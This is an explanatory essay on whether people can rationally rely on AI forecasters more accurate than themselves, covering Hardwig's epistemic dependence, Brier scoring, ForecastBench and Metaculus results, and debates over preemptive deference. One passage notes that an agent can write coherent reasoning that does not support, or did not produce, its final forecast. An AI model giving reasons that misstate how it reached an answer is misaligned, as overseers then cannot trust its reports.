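# Depending on AI forecasters that are more accurate than the people who oversee them

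## What is epistemic dependence on a forecaster?

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because another source holds it, without being able to check the source's grounds. People depend on doctors this way when they accept a diagnosis, and on astronomers when they accept that the universe is billions of years old. AI forecasters are a newer kind of source. They are language models, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that give probabilities for future events. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that by November 2026 such systems equalled or beat the top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The people who use them therefore have to base decisions on a judgment that may be better than their own.

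Imagine a defence minister who must decide this week whether to call up reservists. An AI forecaster puts the chance of war with a neighbouring state in the next six months at 12%, while her own analysts put it at 30%. Over the past few years, the system has been more accurate than the analysts on questions like this one. It lists two hundred sources and gives several pages of argument, but she can't retrace how it got from these to 12%.

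### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person in roughly her position can still believe rationally. He began by listing things he believed with no evidence of his own, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. In each case, he had a reason to think that somebody else had the evidence. He put this as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition p. Hardwig thought B's belief in p was rational even if B had not done the inquiry, perhaps could never learn to do it, could not judge the evidence it produced and might not even understand that evidence.

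Hardwig's main argument is that if rational belief required having the evidence oneself, most beliefs would be irrational. In any complex society, other people know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. Under this requirement, people would become less rational as their society learned more. The same problem applies to specialists. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

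Hardwig went further and argued that a rational layman should not make up his own mind where experts exist. He said that a person who thought for himself about everything would hold "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. In his view, the layman may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are sound. Hardwig allowed exceptions where the layman has grounds to think the expert is biased, dishonest or covering for colleagues. He also said that when experts disagree and the layman cannot rank them, the layman should suspend belief. Deferring means moving one's own probability to, or strongly towards, that of a source one considers better, and philosophers still dispute how complete this deference should be.

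The minister's case fits this account, with two adjustments. Hardwig held that B's reasons concern only A's competence and are no evidence for p itself. A forecaster's record gives some reason to doubt that. If wars have followed about 12% of the time when the system forecast 12%, then the number is evidence about war, and not only about the system. Hardwig conceded in a note that the point depends on what one means by "evidence", and that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's. That claim holds here, because if the system's searches failed this morning, the minister has much less reason to believe its answer, whether she knows it or not.

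The other adjustment concerns who counts as an expert. Hardwig deliberately defined experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry rather than by whether they are right, because it is often impossible to say whose view matches the truth. With forecasters, it is often possible once the outcomes are known. The minister can rank the system above her analysts without knowing how either works, as long as someone has compared their past forecasts with the outcomes.

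Some philosophers doubt that a machine can take the place of A. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists can depend on colleagues whose work they can't inspect because they trust them, but that such trust makes sense only towards agents who can be held accountable for what they do, and AI systems are not such agents. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without that kind of trust, and offers as a counterexample AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The reply seems right about the accuracy of forecasts, because a long track record can support reliance without trust. But it leaves open who is accountable to the country if the 12% turns out to be based on a mistake.

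### Keeping score

If a forecaster gives war a 12% chance, neither war nor peace would prove the forecast wrong. Comparing forecasters therefore requires a rule that turns many probabilities and outcomes into a single number. The usual rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misreport what they thought (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950).

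The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens costs (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the event does not happen, the same forecast costs 0.8², or 0.64. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large.)

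Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.8. Seven times in ten she pays 0.04, and three times in ten she pays 0.64, so her expected score is 0.028 + 0.192 = 0.22. In general, with a true chance p and a forecast f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

For these numbers the right-hand side is 0.21 + 0.01. The 0.01 is the forecaster's error. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so even someone who knew the true chance exactly would expect a score of 0.21. The error term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best on average by stating her honest probability. Brier warned that anyone who hoped to beat the score by answering only 0 or 1, without the skill to justify it, was "fooling nobody but himself".

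In his own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. On his doubled scale, a forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would score 0.44. Halved, those scores are 0.21 and 0.22, the same split as above. The forecaster in the example, who gave different probabilities on different occasions, scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Most of that forecaster's skill was in telling the wet occasions from the dry ones.

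That example also shows the limits of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. The person who said 30% on all ten occasions was perfectly calibrated but didn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A poorly calibrated forecaster can still have real knowledge. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, but that was still more often than after low forecasts. Brier advised adjusting the scale to correct forecasts like these.

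A single outcome is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. If no war comes, the minister's system gets a penalty of 0.0144 and her analysts get 0.09. If war does come, the system gets about 0.77 and the analysts 0.49. Even if 12% is exactly right, the analysts will score better about one time in eight. With the same two forecasts on every question, it would take around fifty independent questions for the system's average lead to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck.

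### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

Two human benchmarks recur in this field. One is the crowd forecast, a single probability computed from many people's forecasts, such as their median. The other is the superforecaster, a person whose past forecasts have been far more accurate than most people's. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the term "superforecaster" to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected testable predictions from experts and found that most did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of very good forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes crowd forecasts and also hires its own group, called Pro forecasters.

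AI forecasters borrow from both. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model work separately on the same question. Each one searches the news, chooses its next search based on what it has found, and writes a draft forecast with reasons. The system uses several copies because single runs are unstable. One run may miss a key fact, another may use the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen), and some variation is chance. A simple average of the drafts was hard to beat. A model that read all the drafts and chose a final number did worse, because it gave outlying drafts too much weight. The researchers got better results from a supervisor model with a narrower job, which looks for points where the drafts disagree and runs further searches to settle them. A final statistical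 step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts that are too cautious, and may give 60% when 85% is right.

Other leading systems work in a similar way. The company Cassi AI built the system that ranked first in July 2026 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system breaks the question into sub-questions, searches for information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

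This design is one reason why the minister can't retrace the 12%. Several drafts went into the number, a supervisor amended the result and a formula stretched it, so no single line of argument leads to it. The written reasons are also a doubtful guide. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that an agent can write out coherent steps and still reach a conclusion those steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting because nobody yet knows the outcome. These reasons may reassure people anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites earlier work in which something that looked like an explanation raised trust even when its content was random.

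Explaining more honestly or more patiently might not close the gap. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path between what the explainer knows and what the listener knows. In that model, explanation can fail even when the two communicate perfectly and share the same goals, and explainers who know more may find it harder. The result comes from theory and simulations and has not been tested on real ministers, but it fits Hardwig's remark that a layman may be unable to see why an expert's reasons are good even after hearing them.

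For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked one of these systems, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040, and forecasters who draw on the same public evidence can share a mistake.

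### An answer that comes too late

Much expert work can never be clearly scored. For example, there will never be a day when everyone learns whether a historian was right about the causes of a war. But once the outcome of a precise question with a deadline is known, it becomes a resolved question, and anyone can score the forecasts made on it. This is the great advantage of depending on others for forecasts. However, the score for the forecast that matters usually comes after the decision, so the minister has to rely on the system's score on other questions and assume that this one resembles them.

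That assumption can fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) deals with an extreme case, the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities, on which no forecaster can have a record. It proposes scoring forecasters on milestones six to 24 months away and weighting their longer-range views accordingly. Even on nearer questions, people with excellent records have been wrong. In an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a mathematics test. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

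The minister's own decision makes the forecasts even harder to score. If she calls up the reservists and no war follows, nobody can say for certain whether the danger was always small or the call-up deterred an attack. She would most like to know how the chance of war changes if she acts, but the systems have a weaker record on questions of that kind. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to a year later thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

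### What is at stake

An overseer is a person responsible for accepting, changing or rejecting an AI forecaster's output. Overseers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more accurate than the alternative. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes much the same two dangers, over-reliance and irrational scepticism.

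Either of them can be hard to tell from good sense when the decision is made. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, a cause his own movement had funded. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He set the forecasts aside because he thought the systems weren't good at predicting such unusual events, and admitted that this was "a bad look" for someone who had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to listen. He may have been right, since nobody had a record of the systems' answers to questions of that sort, but he also had an obvious motive for thinking so.

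The first risk of depending on a forecaster is that people's own judgment may weaken. Harford compares asking for a forecast to having a language model write one's essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has skipped the thinking. He notes that Tetlock and two co-authors found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, a benefit people don't get from just reading a forecast. A minister who stops forming her own estimates may also become worse at noticing when the machine's estimate is odd.

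If many people do what she does, their beliefs may become less varied. Her opposition, the newspapers, allied governments and perhaps the neighbouring state can all consult the same few systems, and each may have good reason to adopt the 12%. But a crowd forecast gets much of its accuracy from people who know different things and err in different directions, and that variety shrinks if everyone starts from the same number.

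Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts from "systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies", and people can use forecasts to shape events as well as to describe them. The usual form of oversight is to have a responsible person approve the output. Hardwig's layman could ask whether the expert had something to gain, and the minister can ask the same about the company that sells her the forecast. But to check whether 12% is the right number, she would normally ask the analysts who said 30%, and their record is worse than the machine's.

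## Are AI forecasters more accurate than people?

By December 2026, the best specialised AI forecasters were clearly more accurate than ordinary members of the public. They were roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Some results put them slightly ahead and others slightly behind, but most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The minister's system only needs to beat her own analysts, not the best forecasters in the world. None of the public tests described below includes government analysts like hers. If hers resemble the experts in Tetlock's early studies, most of whom barely beat chance, a system as accurate as superforecasters should beat them easily. But her analysts may have secret information that no system can search for.

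### Different questions for people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which the institute generates from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often concern one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which language models do well.

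In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still more accurate than every model. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

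"Statistically indistinguishable" means the test could not rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The institute said the results were more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI being more accurate.

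The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered newer questions. Easier questions give lower, and therefore better, Brier scores, so the institute subtracts a measure of difficulty from each score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the adjustment by working through the published code. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price implied a 60% chance and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.4², or 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07, which means she did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of models that answered them.

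The institute then converts the adjusted score into an index that rises with accuracy:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. With C at 0.0769 in August 2026, that gave them an index of 75.6 on market questions. Cassi's system had 76.6.

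The overall index gives equal weight to market and dataset questions. In October 2026, Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI forecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list if all of them happened. That score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 corresponds to about 0.138. On this index, the best AI forecasters are almost as accurate as superforecasters, but language models without special tuning are still slightly less accurate than ordinary people.

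These index numbers can be compared only with others from the same day. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because the newer questions were harder, which raised C.

### Was it a fair race?

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with a "frozen" human result from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. In randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project, teams consistently beat individuals.

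The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because they cover different questions, and the difficulty adjustment may not fully correct for that. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' market questions were ones on which it is easier to beat the market. Correcting for this moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, a negligible change in their favour. The complaint about teamwork is stronger, because no adjustment can show what the same people would have said after talking to one another. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment warned that repeating the old design would only make the human forecasts more recent.

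Another objection, from a forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that many AI systems enter, and with enough attempts one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. In a February 2026 survey covered in the same article, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Many of the superforecasters who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little.

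Good Judgment adds that in its work for clients, it hasn't found that language models match its superforecasters. It concedes that the sample is small, and it gives no scores. Its questions come from real decision makers, so this experience could be more relevant to a minister than a benchmark is, but the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

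Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the January to April 2026 season, in which ten Pro forecasters and 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the ten Pros' forecasts and, separately, those of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, so no bot could get into the team by being lucky on these 99.

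The score for each question compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros had given 70% to an event that happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots had given it 57%, and a score of −1.25 would mean 69%.

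| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | No |

Metaculus calculated that a lead as large as the Pros' in the second quarter of 2025 would occur by chance in about one in 100,000 contests between equally good teams. A year later, the lead had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much in about 94% of such contests.

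That p-value implies the wide interval in the last row of the table. The summer season alone therefore could not rule out a lead of six points for either side, so it doesn't show that the teams are equal. The spring result is more precise. Where the Pros gave 70% to something that happened, the spring interval for the bots runs from 67% to 72%. The 2025 gap has clearly gone, but either side could still have a small lead. Luck could easily explain the change from spring to summer.

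The result also applies only to a team of the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots that entered in the summer, they scored −12.08 against the Pros. An overseer who picks a system without checking its record could therefore do much worse than the result suggests. Individual Pros have also done better against the bots than their team has. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot, and in summer four did. But this ranking adds up points over all questions, so it penalises bots that missed some. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions would have come fifth on its average score.

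### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about 50 or 60 questions, open to amateurs, top forecasters and bots. In September 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, making it the first bot to reach the top ten. Wilson was cautious about the result because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

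In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a bot did win, for the first time in the series. On 20 August, before the contest ended, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places.

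Five places in the top ten are harder to attribute to luck than a single win. But de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, called such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, so he has a reason to talk up the bots. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

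The Cup also shows how ordinary language models compare with the public. Metaculus enters simple bots that run a search and a short standard prompt. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of them came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most entrants answer only some of the questions. Among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of them, the same score also ranked 33rd, in the lower half. The specialised systems do better because of the research procedures built around the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that these procedures improve results as much as about nine months of progress in the models.

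### The market as an opponent

The price on a prediction market is a forecast that combines many people's views. On ForecastBench's market questions, the institute supplies the price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw these prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

Good Judgment suspects that leading AI systems do little more than copy the market price. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated that submitting the supplied price unchanged would score 70.9 on the market index. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, typically scored 68.1 when given the price, which is worse than copying it exactly. Without the price they typically scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. However, copying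 alone can't explain the scores of Cassi's system (76.6) or the superforecasters (75.6).

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, correcting for the number of tests because a few entries would look good by luck. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Two entries were significantly more accurate without the correction: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it's fair to test these two without it because other people had already singled them out. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for ranking so high on the same leaderboard.

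Dominus is also too harsh in saying that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it was shown. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. That price is harder to beat, although a system with web access might have been able to look it up. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored better than copying the supplied price would have, but some of those will have been lucky.

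The best AI system and the superforecasters therefore each seem to improve a little on the market, but the evidence for either is thin. In a *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system only matched the market on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI's was briefly below 90%. One such success proves little, because on the Brier score a 90% forecast of something that happens is only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast.

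The larger worry for the minister is that there may be no market on her question. A high score on ForecastBench's market questions partly reflects the ability to improve on a good existing forecast, which she may not have.

### Finance, politics and AI itself

In July 2026, Alexander's best guess on Astral Codex Ten was that bots were very slightly better than the top humans at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at forecasting everything else. Preseen's bot had recently beaten every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions. One founder told Alexander his own AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believed this, but trading profits are a poor measure of accuracy. A bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, which no person can do, and founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it.

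The spring FutureEval results fit the same pattern. The bots scored 3.47 points better than the Pros on numerical questions, but 2.51 worse on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 worse on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight, since there were only 27 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

Good Judgment doubts that the benchmarks contain much real geopolitics. It points out that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which anyone can settle with a sports database. It says its clients ask about unfamiliar political situations and new risks with little data.

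Most tests also cover short periods. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved by May, so the longest ran for less than five months. The minister's question about the next six months covers a slightly longer period. Longer tests are hard to run when the systems change so fast, because a five-year forecast from a 2026 system can't be scored until 2031.

AI progress is an exception, because people and machines have both forecast it badly. Matching superforecasters on this subject is therefore little evidence that an AI forecaster is reliable. Alexander wrote in November that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did.

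### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. In the passage that Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, they argue that such events have a high "irreducible error" because chance plays a large part in them, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. They say chess is different because human limitations left machines plenty of room to do better.

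Kapoor and Narayanan in effect claim that trained people's geopolitical forecasts are already close to the true probabilities. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and only the second term depends on the forecaster. If that term is already small for trained people, even a perfect machine could gain very little on them.

However, the first term, the uncertainty of the event, depends on what the forecaster knows. An election can look like a coin toss to someone who has read only the national papers but much less uncertain to someone who has seen the early counts. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer one Cup question. He says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. An AI that finds more of the relevant facts could get below a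 limit that looked fixed to people. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the decisive facts in geopolitics are often secret or don't exist yet, as when a president hasn't decided whether to order an attack.

The evidence so far fits both sides. In FutureEval, the bots rose quickly to the level of the Pros and were still there one season later, which could mean either that they had reached a ceiling or that they were about to pass the Pros. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, said he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expected the answer to start becoming clear by mid-2027 and to be decisive a year later.

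To refute the prediction, AI forecasters would have to repeatedly beat a team of trained people, equipped with simple software, on the same geopolitical questions. A bot victory in FutureEval would not be enough, because its questions range from sport to cryptocurrency and the lead might come from the economic ones. The word "meaningfully" in the prediction is also open to dispute. With well over a thousand questions like those of spring 2026, Metaculus could detect a one-point lead. But that is equivalent to forecasting 70.7% where the Pros forecast 70%, and Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably deny that the difference was meaningful.

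## When is it rational to adopt a better forecaster's probability as your own?

Suppose the defence minister accepts that the system has a better record than her analysts. She could adopt its 12% as her own probability, or she could treat it as strong evidence, weigh it with everything else she knows, and end up at 15% or 20%.

Philosophers debated this question about human experts before it arose for AI. Preemption is the view that one should stop weighing one's own reasons and let an authority's judgment replace them. On the total-evidence view, one should weigh the authority's judgment, as a strong reason, together with one's other evidence.

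### The track-record argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs in 2012. One of her examples is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows he is in a hurry and what a ticket would cost, but neither plays any part in his decision. Zagzebski thinks people can treat someone else's belief in the same way if they honestly judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out themselves.

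Raz's main argument is that a person can match the error rate of a more accurate authority only by following that authority every time. Suppose she instead makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. Her error rate falls to the authority's where she ends up agreeing with it, but she is wrong as often as before where she still disagrees. Lackey (2018) calls this the track-record argument, and quotes it before attacking it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

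Suppose a system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its user answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 questions in every 100, and the system will be right on 32 of those. If the user keeps her own answer on 11 of those 44, chosen without any special insight, she will be right on about three and wrong on eight. Her overall accuracy will be 75%, instead of the 80% she would get by always using the system's answer.

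Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

With probabilities, a compromise does less harm than this suggests. If 12% is the best estimate possible from all the evidence, moving halfway to the analysts' 30% adds about 0.008 to the minister's expected Brier score, and adopting the full 30% adds four times as much. But if the analysts have evidence the system lacks, 12% isn't the best estimate.

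### Objections to preemption

Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats without discarding their own reasons if they gave the authority enough weight to always outweigh those reasons. She adds that some policies should do even better than always following the authority, such as following it except when its answer is highly doubtful.

That policy works only if the user is right in more than half the cases where she overrides a yes-or-no answer. In the example above, she was right in three out of 11. Strong doubt may be a better guide than chance to which answers she should override, but it can also mislead. Grundmann uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show this in *Preemptive Authority*. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3,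 yet about 85% of people in studies keep their first door, and the right answer seems obviously wrong to most of them.

Lackey's stronger objection is that preemption leaves no way to reject an absurd judgment. Zagzebski considered a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She said the patient may stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his belief about the doctor. Lackey answers that this is just weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. She sees the same problem when two authorities disagree. If each one's word replaces all the listener's other reasons, the listener has no reasons left for choosing between them.

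In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger objects to preemption in cases where the person and the authority already agree. Suppose the minister had reached 12% herself, for good reasons. Under preemption, she would set those reasons aside and believe 12% only because it is the system's forecast. She would have the same number but understand it less. Jäger would rather have authorities help people see how their own reasons fit together. Dormandy argues that using the authority's reason together with one's own can lead to the truth just as well as full preemption. She also thinks that someone who discards every reason except the authority's is no longer justified in her belief.

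Grundmann has a better argument for preemption than the one from track records. A good expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict counts it twice and moves away from a judgment she herself considers better. Grundmann says this doesn't hold if the layperson has reason to think that she knows something relevant the expert doesn't, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one reasonable answer.

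Grundmann also lets the layperson use evidence from outside the expert's field. She can point out that other experts disagree, or that the expert has contradicted himself. A minister who knows no military history can still object if a system gives war a 12% chance and peace a 95% chance. But he accepts that a patient in an isolated community, with no way of learning what other doctors prescribe, might rationally believe the doctor about the 4,000 pills.

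It is hard to adopt a probability that seems absurd, even from a better forecaster. When the forecaster is software, doing so without checking would be a mistake, because the system may have failed a search or misread the question. A user's sense that something is wrong is therefore a good reason to run the system again, but a much weaker reason to replace the forecast with her own.

### Lange's rule for AI

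Lange thinks the objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is an AI system. Because such a system is often right and its workings are hidden, users may assume that its answer already takes into account whatever they know. It may also show no hesitation or other sign that a question is beyond its competence. If it gives an answer without reasons, a user who drops her own reasons has none to replace them. Where AI systems also select what people read, users may never see the material that would make them doubt the answer.

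This applies only in part to AI forecasters. A forecaster that gives a probability of 55% is expressing doubt quite clearly, the better systems list their sources, and public contests show how often AI forecasters are wrong. Lange's worry about hidden workings still applies, since the reasons a system writes down may not have produced its number.

His alternative is a version of the total-evidence view. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of these holds:

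- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

On an ordinary question where none of the four exceptions applies, Lange's user adopts the system's answer, as Zagzebski's would. The exceptions also overlap with Grundmann's, since both sets cover evidence the expert lacks, questions outside the field and disagreement among experts. The two sides disagree about what a person should do with her own reasons, but they would often tell the minister to write down the same probability.

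Lange says few current AI systems meet his conditions for deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. The best AI forecasters have unusually good public records on short-range questions, so they may come close too, but their developers keep changing them.

### Can a dependent user apply it?

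The minister can check the domain without being able to forecast, by asking the company for the system's record on questions about war with a horizon of about six months. The hard part is deciding which past questions are similar enough. Good forecasts of share prices are weak evidence that the system can forecast an invasion, and a dozen good forecasts of border clashes might be more useful to her than a thousand of them.

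Signs of unreliability take longer to appear. A ministry that asked five such questions a year would need ten years to collect the fifty or so needed to distinguish the system's accuracy from the analysts', and by then the company would have replaced the system many times. The ministry therefore has to rely on someone who scores forecasts on a larger scale.

She can easily get a second AI forecast, perhaps for only a few dollars. If it is 35%, it differs enough from the first to show her there is a problem. Close agreement, such as a second forecast of 13%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because both systems may use the same underlying model and news reports.

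The hardest part is recognising evidence that the system lacks. The system certainly hasn't seen an intercepted message in a locked safe. It may or may not have seen a speech reported in a local newspaper, and a list of two hundred links won't show how much each source affected the forecast. Lange suggests giving the system the missing facts and asking again. That works for the speech, but the minister probably can't send the intercept to a private company. She then has to judge for herself how much it should change the forecast, which takes some of the forecasting skill she was relying on the system to provide.

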